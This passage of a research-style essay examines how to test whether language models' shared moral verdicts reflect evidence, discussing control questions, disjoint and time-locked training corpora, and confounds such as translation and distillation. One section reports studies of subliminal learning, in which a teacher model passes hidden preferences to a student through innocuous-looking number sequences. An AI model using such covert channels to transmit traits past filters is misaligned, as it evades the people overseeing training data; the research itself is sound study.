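Adding non-moral questions would give researchers an answer key for at least part of the test. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) is a partial precedent. It compared factual and moral questions in the same nine models. On factual questions, the models responded differently to pressure towards the right answer than to pressure towards a wrong one. On moral questions, the direction of the pressure made almost no difference. This contrast remained when the researchers kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models had initially agreed. Without the factual questions, it would have been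 harder to tell whether the models ignored the direction of pressure on all questions or only on moral ones.

For experiments on training text, two kinds of control item would be useful together. This is a proposal, not an established method.

The first kind would be conventions, which should match each model's training corpus. If researchers train one model on British text and another on American text, the first should write "colour" and the second "color". If both write "color", American text may have leaked into the British corpus, or later training may have overridden the British spelling. Any moral agreement between the two models would then be suspect too.

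The second kind would cover arithmetic and basic facts, where a model's answers should not depend on which corpus it was trained on. Both models should answer that seven times eight is fifty-six and that people die without water. If they disagree on such questions, the models may be too weak, or the prompts too confusing, for a moral disagreement to mean much.

The researchers could then see which kind of control the moral answers resemble. The controls would need to include some very widespread conventions, because these can also survive a change of corpus. Models trained on British and American text should both give seven as the number of days in a week, although nothing in nature requires it. If "flogging is wrong" survives only as well as "a week has seven days", its survival is poor evidence that the models learned it from reports of harm. If a moral answer changes, the researchers can't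 safely conclude that it was only a convention, because losing good evidence can also change an answer.

### Choosing the moral questions

A test with many easy cases will make models look alike. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five leading models 100 moral scenarios that had no answer key. All five reached the same verdict on 79. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 across the whole set but 0.08, close to chance, on the 21 disputed scenarios.

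The figure is low partly because Madur selected the 21 scenarios by looking for disagreement. Five models form ten pairs, and a split vote on a yes-no question leaves at most six pairs in agreement. The average was 5.4, so the usual split was probably four models against one. Researchers could avoid this problem by using human disagreement to identify the hard cases before they question any models.

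Models can agree much less on messier cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven older models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Krippendorff's alpha between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, where negative values mean less agreement than chance. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared that person in 87%.

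Another problem with well-known cases is that the models may have been trained on them. Snoswell and colleagues found that 96% of the papers in their survey used fixed sets of cases, and newer models' training data could include these cases along with published answers. Two models that have memorized the same discussion of a trolley problem have a common source for their answers to it.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared published cases with new ones. In their first experiment, six models and members of the public analysed 12 short cases from earlier research, and another 590 people compared pairs of analyses. Four models did significantly better than the public at picking out the morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse. GPT-4o's advantage corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's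 to about 53%.

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time Claude, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and no model did significantly better. Claude's result corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. But no model differed significantly from the public in drawing a clear overall conclusion.

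The reversal suggests that familiar test cases can make models look better than they are, but it doesn't prove that the models had memorised the answers. The second set of vignettes was newer, and its moral content was harder to identify, so either change could have caused the drop. The human answers also came from different people, and GPT-4o had helped to rewrite the new cases. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, researchers could test familiar cases with irrelevant detail added and new cases without it.

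Small changes to familiar cases can help detect memorised answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test that reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning. People's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at only 0.54, while ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less. If two models still give the usual verdict on a familiar case after its morally relevant facts have changed, they probably agree because they recognise the case.

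Experiments on agreement should include new cases in which the relevant facts are mixed in with ordinary details. Researchers should also ask each model what happened in the story, because if one model condemns a manager and another doesn't, they may have different moral views, or one may have missed the sentence in which the manager hid the safety report.

### Wording, forced choices, refusals and repeated answers

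Even with good questions, the way researchers ask them can create or hide agreement. In one study that MINT Lab describes, leading models gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when the same dilemma appeared in different forms. Madur found consistency between 90% and 100%, but used only ten pairs of rewordings. If a model changes its own answer in 20% of rewordings, a 20% disagreement with another model could come entirely from sensitivity to wording.

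The answer format can also make models agree. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. Two models with this habit would often agree regardless of the question. Ali moved the correct answer through all four positions and gave the model credit for a question only if it answered correctly every time. For moral questions, researchers could require a model to choose the same verdict wherever it appears among the options.

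Rating scales have a similar weakness. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), five of 56 models gave the same number for every item on a personality questionnaire, even when items had opposite meanings. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate a very large vocabulary to separate this kind of general habit from judgments about particular words. Some models gave higher or lower ratings overall, and these differences were especially large for morality. Pairing each moral statement with its opposite would help expose such habits.

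A forced choice can also make weak opinions look like firm agreement. If two models each have a 55% probability of calling an act wrong, "wrong" is the most likely answer for both, and a yes-no test records perfect agreement. Researchers can record the probabilities along with the verdicts. They can also ask for an open answer, since some models hedge unless the prompt forces a choice.

If a model refuses to answer, leaving out the question may bias the sample towards uncontroversial cases. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, reduced refusals by replacing personal phrases such as "your life" with "human life", but this also changes the question's meaning. In Ali's data, software could not read 1.3% of replies as a single answer, but these few replies were spread across 217 of 500 questions. It seems better to report refusals as a separate kind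 of answer, especially because two models that refuse the same questions may share only a company policy. Base models may continue the question instead of answering it, and a model trained on nothing written after 1930 might not understand a modern survey item.

Researchers also have to decide whether models should reason before answering. In Kohli's study, written reasoning raised the average correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Madur found that switching on the models' reasoning modes changed between 1% and 9% of moral verdicts, depending on the model. Researchers comparing models should therefore give them the same instructions, and ideally run the test both with and without reasoning.

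Finally, a single answer may not be typical of the model. Libovický measured the average squared difference between models' answers and human survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned in writing and always chose the most likely next word, its distance from average American answers was 0.188. When it chose words partly at random over repeated runs, the distance fell to 0.022. Distances between countries in the study ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The model therefore looked fairly close to American opinion when its words were chosen partly at random, but always choosing the most likely word made it look further away than any of these countries were from each other. Libovický recommends taking dozens of samples.

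However, repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests that asked a model each question 50 times. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Repeated samples can show how consistent a model's moral verdict is, but researchers should count the model only once.

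## Training on disjoint and culturally separated corpora

Even with good questions, researchers need models that could have disagreed. One way to make them is to train two models from scratch on disjoint corpora. But corpora with no documents in common can still be alike in almost every other way, so the meaning of the result depends on how researchers divide the text.

The simplest method is a random split. Researchers shuffle a large English collection, give half the documents to each model, and delete near-copies so that the same newspaper article doesn't appear in both halves. If both models condemn flogging, they can't both have learned to do so from a single article. But a random split removes little else that the models share. An editor who wrote 400 columns would have about 200 in each half, and both halves would contain the same mixture of reports, sermons and prejudices. The models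 could therefore still agree because they learned the same bias.

A split by language or region also removes most shared authors. A model trained on Finnish text and one trained on Korean text would learn from different journalists, novelists and forum users. But those writers may have read the same books in translation and followed the same world news, so moral judgments can still pass from one corpus to the other.

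Texts from societies that had little contact offer the widest separation. If the writers of two societies never read each other, even in translation, neither group could have taken its moral judgments from the other. They could still have inherited the same custom from a common ancestor, and both would have human bodies and brains.

All of these splits would be worth running. Models trained on random halves of a corpus should agree about as often as two models trained on the same text, which gives a baseline. If models trained on separate languages agree less than that, the drop roughly measures how much shared authors and a shared language contributed to the agreement.

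There is some evidence that shared documents matter less than one might expect. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models of identical design, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight further languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. It then measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts between pairs of opposites, such as "individual" and "collective". The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another.

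Mukherjee and colleagues ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with non-overlapping ones. If shared documents made the models alike, separate documents should have widened the gap between them. When both models saw the same amount of English, the median gap beyond ordinary variation rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, on a scale with no natural unit. When both received the same total amount of training, it fell from 0.53 to 0.32. Randomly splitting a corpus would therefore probably leave most of the models' agreement in place. But the study measured associations between concepts rather than moral verdicts, and large commercial models memorise more of their documents than these small models could.

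### Two civilisations, two models

In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans points out that there was once "more of a firewall between civilizations". In 500 or 1200 AD, China and India had texts that nobody in the West knew, and vice versa. Evans suggests training one model only on Western texts and another only on Chinese texts, or combining the two in a way no scholar of the time could have.

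Evans wanted to explore how intellectual history might have gone if ideas had come into contact earlier. The same pair of models would also suit a moral test. If a model trained on Greek and Latin texts and a model trained on early Chinese texts both condemned a son who let his parents starve, it would be hard to explain their agreement by copying between the two literatures.

Separating the corpora rules out borrowing, but both literatures could still have developed the same bias independently. Greek, Roman and early Chinese writers mostly accepted slavery, so the two models might also agree that it is acceptable.

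The two traditions were also not completely isolated from each other. Chinese translations of Indian Buddhist scriptures existed by the second century AD, and India had been in contact with the Greek world since Alexander. Researchers would have to choose early texts or remove the imported ones. Evans also warns of leakage through metadata, and says old text carries a "shadow of the future" because later people decided what to keep. If modern editors preferred the ancient Chinese texts that sounded most like Western philosophy, their choices would make the two models look more alike.

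The greatest practical difficulty is the shortage of text. Evans says that a model might need 50 trillion words, and far fewer survive from the ancient world. A language model could paraphrase the real documents to produce more text with the same content, but if a modern model paraphrased both collections, it would give them a common source. Evans proposes training a weak model on the clean old text and using it to write the extra material. In this experiment, each civilisation would need its own weak model. Time-locked models already exist in several languages, including Chinese and Polish.

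### What strictly monolingual models share

Living languages have much more text, and researchers have already trained separate models on many of them. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, trained 1,154 small models for 350 languages. They trained each model from scratch on one language, with its own vocabulary of tokens. The largest had 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the equivalent of one gigabyte of English text.

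In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used these models to test whether training on different languages leads to similar internal representations. A model represents each sentence as a long list of numbers. Two separately trained models will produce unrelated-looking lists for the same sentence, but the relations between sentences may still be similar in both models, just as two maps of a city can use different coordinates and show the same layout.

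The researchers therefore compared relationships between sentences. They gave each model the same set of sentences in its own language and measured how similar the model's lists were for each pair. They then compared the two models' patterns of similarity using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a statistic that runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's lists are rotated.

Across 36 pairs of models in nine languages, CKA averaged 0.78 on one standard set of translations. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched their translations. Both tests used the same models and sentences, so the difference must come from what the sentences meant. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training text, which is probably too little to explain the result.

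More training text made the models more alike. CKA rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It was also higher between related languages (0.82 for English and German) than between unrelated ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic). Five larger models in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, built by different research groups, had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

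Zhou and colleagues next tried to convert one model's representations into another's. If the rows of *X* are the English model's lists for some sentences and the rows of *Y* are the German model's lists for their translations, they looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

‖*XW* − *Y*‖², subject to *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*

The condition restricts *W* to rotations and reflections, which can turn or flip a cloud of points but can't stretch or bend it. The researchers fitted *W* on 80% of about 5,000 translated sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. After applying *W*, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 89% of the time, up from 0.2% without it. More flexible conversions reached about 81%. The models had therefore arranged these sentences in nearly the same way.

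The last experiment tested whether a model could use another model's representation. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same phrase in German, but about Japan. In such a case, the researchers copied the English model's representation at the word "France", rotated it, and used it to replace the German model's representation at the word for Japan. In 85% of 870 such cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the country in the English prompt.

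For five target languages, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%. Copying numbers within a single model, which sets a ceiling, succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases. Random numbers succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English numbers did worse. The measure counts any rise in probability as a success, so it doesn't show how often the model would have named the new capital. The researchers also tuned the starting layer for copying to each language. But with a fixed starting layer, the same rotations beat random numbers on all seven kinds of fact tested between English and German, four of them by a clear margin.

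### What this implies for moral verdicts

These results make one part of the case for shared evidence more plausible. Models trained on entirely different documents can learn the same facts and organise them similarly because the documents describe the same world. Two such models could therefore learn separately that whipping injures a person.

Two models with similar representations could still give different moral verdicts. Their corpora can contain the same facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but differ on whether flogging is wrong. The German and English words for flogging could occupy matching positions in the two models, even if the word usually appears with discipline in one corpus and with cruelty in the other. Moral judgment is only one of the many ways in which sentences differ, so two models could differ on it and still score highly on overall similarity.

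Matching moral representations would not show that the models had learned from evidence either. If English and German writers held the same prejudice, their models might represent it similarly, and a rotation could map it from one model to the other as easily as it maps the name of a capital. Researchers could test whether the two models represent wrongness in compatible ways by copying the English model's activations for a cruel act into the German model as it processes a sentence about a kind one, then checking whether the verdict changes. This test would not show where either model learned its representation.

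Researchers also dispute how far separately trained models converge in general. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models improve, they approach a common statistical picture of reality. Critics have found that the evidence weakens under more demanding tests. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that both sides measured the wrong thing. For pairs of language models, the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average similarity of 0.91 after rotation, while the positions of the concepts themselves had a similarity of only 0.36. But these models, which included Llama, Gemma and Mistral, learned from overlapping web text, so Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which separated the text, is more relevant here.

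### The missing moral test

No published study appears to have put moral questions to text-generating models trained from scratch on separate languages. The closest experiment used encoders, which represent sentences as numbers but don't write replies. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared separately trained encoders for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German.

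The researchers put verbs with good and bad associations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" They found the direction along which each model's representations of these questions varied most, and treated it as a scale from bad to good. They scored new phrases by their position on that scale. The five models' scores correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92, and with human ratings at 0.76 to 0.86.

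The models' apparent moral agreement across languages may partly reflect two common sources. The researchers translated the test questions from English, and they had tuned every model on the same English collection of sentence pairs, or on translations of it, to improve how it represented whole sentences. Before this tuning, the scores of the English, Czech and German models barely correlated with human ratings. The tuning may only have made existing moral information easier to read, but it may also have supplied some of the agreement.

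The test was also easy, which tends to make models look alike. It used short phrases, and single words often influenced the models' scores. The English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of "like you". On a standard questionnaire about moral values, none of the models matched the average pattern of human answers.

A better test would compare the probabilities that each model assigns to "wrong" and "acceptable" after a short case, and would include the control items on spelling and arithmetic. The Goldfish models are too weak for this. They score close to chance on reasoning tests, with 28% on a reading test where guessing would get 25%. The five larger models in Zhou and colleagues' study are better candidates. Native speakers should write some of the cases in each language, because a set translated entirely from English would favour distinctions made in English.

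Scaling this up would be harder. Zhou and colleagues stopped at around a billion parameters because most larger models that developers call monolingual were trained on measurable amounts of text in other languages.

### Galton's problem

Even perfectly monolingual models might not be independent, because the societies that wrote their text weren't. Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in about 350 cultures. Tylor found that certain customs tended to occur together and inferred that societies pass through similar stages. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the cultures might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from the same ancestors, so Tylor might have counted one invention many times.

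The objection became known as Galton's problem, and it applies to languages too. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that two languages may share a feature because of common ancestry or contact. English and German, for example, have related grammars, but their speakers have also translated each other's books for centuries. A score for grammatical distance can't separate these two causes of the similarity between the English and German models.

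Researchers first tried to solve the problem by choosing unrelated societies. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, for instance, contains 186 societies selected to have as few historical links as possible. According to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*, later work still found significant correlations between related societies in the sample. Other researchers grouped countries into regions with a common history, but this left them with only six to ten data points. Choosing separate corpora would involve the same trade-off between many related corpora and a few unrelated ones.

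Another approach keeps the related cases and adjusts for their history. As *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts, biologists pioneered methods based on family trees. Suppose ten societies ban lending at interest, and eight of them descend from one society that already had the ban. A simple count gives ten cases, but the tree suggests only about three separate origins. Family trees are less suited to customs that pass between neighbours. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* lists alternatives based on geographical distance and on statistical models of groups.

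Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited studies comparing countries' economic development and values. Few controlled for links between countries, and their simulations suggested that most of the common controls don't work well enough.

Under Kish's formula, 20 societies whose moral views have an average correlation of 0.3 count as about three independent societies (20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3). As with models, though, a correlation calculated from the answers alone would discount societies that agree because they are all correct.

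Anthropologists' methods could avoid this problem by estimating dependence from history instead of from the answers. Researchers could score each pair of corpora for shared ancestry, distance, trade and translation, then check whether models trained on closely linked corpora agree more. If agreement stayed high for the least connected pairs, borrowing would be a poor explanation for it. One weakness of this proposal is that neighbouring societies often face the same circumstances, so adjusting for their connections could also remove some agreement that rests on good evidence. Another is that the 45 pairs formed by ten models are not independent observations, because each model appears in nine of them.

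### Translation, scripture, empire and the web

Translation is the easiest link to overlook. A corpus entirely in Korean can still contain translations of John Stuart Mill, which software that looks for English text would not detect. The 0.1% figure in Zhou and colleagues' audit therefore puts a limit on the amount of English text, but not on the amount of text translated from English.

Bible translations can put the same moral text into the corpora of languages that otherwise have little in common. For some small languages, a Bible translation is the only sizeable text available to researchers. Chang and colleagues excluded languages that had only biblical data, but if a corpus consists of a Bible and a few hundred web pages, much of its moral text could still come from the Bible. If models trained on two such corpora both classified theft as wrong, the agreement might come from the same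 commandment.

Empires spread laws as well as books. British officials wrote the Indian Penal Code of 1860, which made sex between men a crime, and colonial governments copied that provision in places such as Singapore and Burma. Later newspapers in those countries might condemn homosexuality in several unrelated languages, but part of that agreement would go back to a few British lawyers, a connection that a family tree of languages would not show.

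The web has added faster ways for text to pass between languages. News agencies sell the same report to newspapers around the world, and websites publish machine translations of their pages. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights exists in more than 500 languages. A researcher could remove known translations and news reports that match across languages, and exclude legal and religious texts with a foreign origin. But nobody could remove everything that an author had learned from a foreign book, so splitting modern text by language can reduce the influence of common sources but not eliminate it.

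### Why existing models don't separate the sources

Leading American and Chinese models write fluent English and Chinese because each has learned from a great deal of text in both languages, so comparing an American model with a Chinese one does not compare separate corpora. Agreement between them could come from the same English web pages. Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because the models differ in design, filtering and post-training, and their developers answer to different governments.

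Another common design puts the same questions to a multilingual model in several languages. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a 36-item moral questionnaire in eight languages and found substantial differences between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that verdicts varied with the language of the prompt. These studies are useful for checking whether a model treats its users consistently, but they don't compare models trained separately on each language. Training on English and Arabic, for example, adjusted the same weights, so an answer in Arabic may depend mostly on what the model learned from English text.

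One sign of this is that multilingual models vary less between languages than people do. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people drew from 14 stories, one from each of 14 cultures, after translating every story into every language. Leading models such as GPT-4o wrote morals that people liked, but these varied less between languages than the human ones and drew on a narrower set of values. The human morals also differed little between languages, since two people's morals for a story were only slightly more alike when they wrote in the same language, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

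### Links through model-written text

Models can also be linked through text that other models wrote. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student may learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls distillation a central tool in modern model development.

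Distillation could ruin an experiment on separate corpora. If researchers had too little Swahili text and asked an American chatbot to write more, the Swahili model would share no documents with an English model, but it would learn the chatbot's moral views from the generated text.

Deleting the obvious moral statements from the chatbot's text might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these sequences, which contained no reference to cats, still sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning.

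At first, subliminal learning seemed unlikely to link models with separate histories. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it works mainly when teacher and student began training from the same initial weights, and that it occurs only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also attributes the effect to this training method.

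Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that neither condition is necessary. They observed the effect when training whole models, and when teacher and student had different initializations, training text, sizes or architectures. In one model family, when teacher and student had different initializations and corpora, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal was stronger than any comparison student's in 37% of runs. The typical increase in those runs was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.6 when teacher and student came from the same model. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

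Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. The random draws still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. A person reading the sequences would have had no obvious reason to remove them.

These experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, and some of the strongest results came after so much training that the student models got worse at predicting ordinary text. They don't show that a model could pass on a view about flogging through a list of numbers. Still, in an experiment on separate sources, excluding model-written text altogether would be safer than filtering it. Software that prepares the text also calls for caution, because if one classifier chose the "high-quality" documents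 for both corpora, its biases would shape both models.

Researchers also need to check recent human writing for AI-generated text. Wu and Piper asked their participants not to use AI, but still discarded about 12% of the supposedly human morals because they were too similar to the models' answers. Researchers who pay native speakers to write new moral cases could end up with cases written by the same chatbot in every language.

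## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

Researchers can also separate corpora by date. Corpora in different languages can share opinions through translation, as when a Finnish newspaper translates a London editorial, but a writer in 1930 could not have read an opinion from 1990. If a model trained only on text from before the cutoff date produces text condemning flogging, that judgment can't have come from later writers, as long as the corpus contains no later text.

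A cutoff date keeps later writing out of a model's training text, but a model trained on today's web still learns from older writing. Many older books are on the web, and modern authors grew up reading them. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1931 and a model trained on today's web both condemn theft. Recent opinion can't be the only reason they agree, but the web model may still be repeating what authors wrote before 1931. If the two models disagree and differ only in their training text, the difference in text must be the cause.

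### Talkie and its modern twin

One of the largest time-locked models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose that date because works from before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

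Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to read the words off scanned pages. Conventional software makes so many mistakes that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output performs only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer transcription software built on AI models is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

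Catalogue dates can be wrong, so the team also wrote software to find short runs of words typical of a later period, and removed the documents it flagged. They then trained talkie from scratch instead of starting with an existing model's weights.

The same team trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin is a much better comparison than a commercial assistant, which would also differ from talkie in size, design and post-training. The two models' training texts still differ in more than date, since web pages contain no scanning errors and cover different subjects.

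The twin is also somewhat more capable. It scored higher on average in standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

### Other periods and languages

Several other groups have trained time-locked models. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* introduces Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs from a team at the University of Zurich. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues' *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained mostly on books in Harvard's library. Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the method to Classical Chinese, and Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applies it to Polish.

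| Model | Language | Dates of the text | Parameters (largest version) | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | English | cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | before 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |
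| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 1800–1918 | 349 million | 3.1 billion words |

A family of models with different cutoff dates can help researchers date a moral change. If they got approval of a practice from the Ranke-4B model with a 1913 cutoff and condemnation of it from the one with a 1946 cutoff, they could search the text from the years between for the cause.

Experiments with the Chinese and Polish models could in principle separate sources by both date and language, which would be close to Evans's proposal for two civilisations. But the models are small and only continue text, so they would probably struggle with a moral case several sentences long. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements.

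### How later text gets in

A wrong date is the simplest way for later text to enter the corpus. Library records may date a journal volume by the year the journal first appeared, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a pre-1913 document. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could answer a question about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced the answer to a source misdated in this way. Such a source could also contain the moral views of the 1960s.

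Chinese texts were even harder to date, because the digital collections give no publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model's training text was supposed to stop at 1840, but when Liu gave it the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to that year, it continued with the next reign name.

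Liu then had a modern Claude model re-date the books from their titles and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or scholars. The model trained on the cleaned corpus no longer named the next reign. But a further search of the corpus found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Even a correctly dated work can carry later additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Some later text did get past talkie's filter. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the full model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

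Researchers check for leaked text from after the cutoff by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of dated events. They add up the pretraining penalty, −ln *p* per token, over a description and divide by ln 2 times the description's length in bytes, which gives bits per byte. A model trained without later text should predict descriptions of later events less well, and talkie's bits per byte do rise for events after 1930.

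Another check is to ask directly about the events, as Luo and colleagues did with 1,744 events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for almost none after it. When the researchers did not require the right year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

These checks are good at finding leaked facts, but leaked moral views would be harder to notice. Suppose an editor in 1960 added a note calling an old pamphlet's defence of flogging shameful. The note would mention no event after 1930, and all its words would have been familiar then. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values are difficult to detect. Liu's tests of the finished Chinese model did not detect even ordinary later text that Liu already knew was in the corpus.

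Researchers therefore need to know how much later text a corpus contains and how much would change a model's verdicts. Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the Polish corpus is later text from a library of transcribed literature, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. It is not known whether that is enough to affect answers to moral questions. Researchers could test this by adding measured amounts of later moral writing to a clean corpus, perhaps 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and training a small model on each version. If verdicts barely changed at 1%, leaks of a few tenths of a percent would be unlikely to explain agreement with modern models.

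### What survives from the past

Even if every text in a corpus were dated correctly, the corpus would still carry what Evans calls the "shadow of the future", because later generations chose which books to keep and which to scan. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from the Harvard collection. Kocur leaves out the Polish National Library's collection of old newspapers because its text was not openly available when the project gathered its data.

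This selection could make the past look more modern than it was. If librarians scanned abolitionist pamphlets sooner than defences of slavery, a model trained on text from before 1860 would seem more opposed to slavery than most writers of the time. The selection could also leave out moral evidence. Poor and colonised people had fewer chances to publish, so a corpus may contain many accounts of a famine by officials and hardly any by the people who starved.

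### A modern judge in post-training

Post-training can bring modern views back into a model even if all its pretraining text predates the cutoff. To avoid this, Levine and colleagues made their first set of requests and replies from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of using existing collections of chatbot conversations.

The next stages relied on modern models. During preference training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well talkie's replies followed instructions. Talkie then learned from selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this inevitably gave talkie some modern traits. After the process, their earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists common on the web.

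Claude may have preferred replies that sounded considerate to a modern reader, even though it wasn't judging talkie's morals. Researchers should therefore run moral tests on the base model as well. If the base model's answers approve of a practice and the conversational version's answers condemn it, the condemnation probably came from post-training.

Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every reply in its post-training data could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the replies but doesn't remove all modern influence, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand replies and a modern model helped decide which replies were good enough to keep.

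### Why telling a modern model to forget is not enough

Training a model from scratch is expensive. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 would be cheaper, if it worked. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions of this kind on three large models. An instruction counted as successful if it moved the model from its present-day answer towards one that fitted the earlier date.

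The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions of fact, such as who was president, and 70% on words that had changed meaning. It worked only 19.2% of the time when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should have expected the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody then knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

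Models that reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts based on recall, again mostly on indirect questions. Success rates may therefore keep rising.

Moral attitudes are harder for a model to set aside than facts such as the date of the Olympics. A model can infer that a pandemic in 2020 falls after the cutoff, but it has no similar date for the thousands of sentences that made one word sound cruel and another respectable.

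A modern model that answers as someone from 1930 predicts what that person would say from modern text, some of it by historians and some from films and novels with old-fashioned villains. Even convincing answers would show how the modern corpus portrays 1930, but researchers want to know what follows from the text of 1930 alone.

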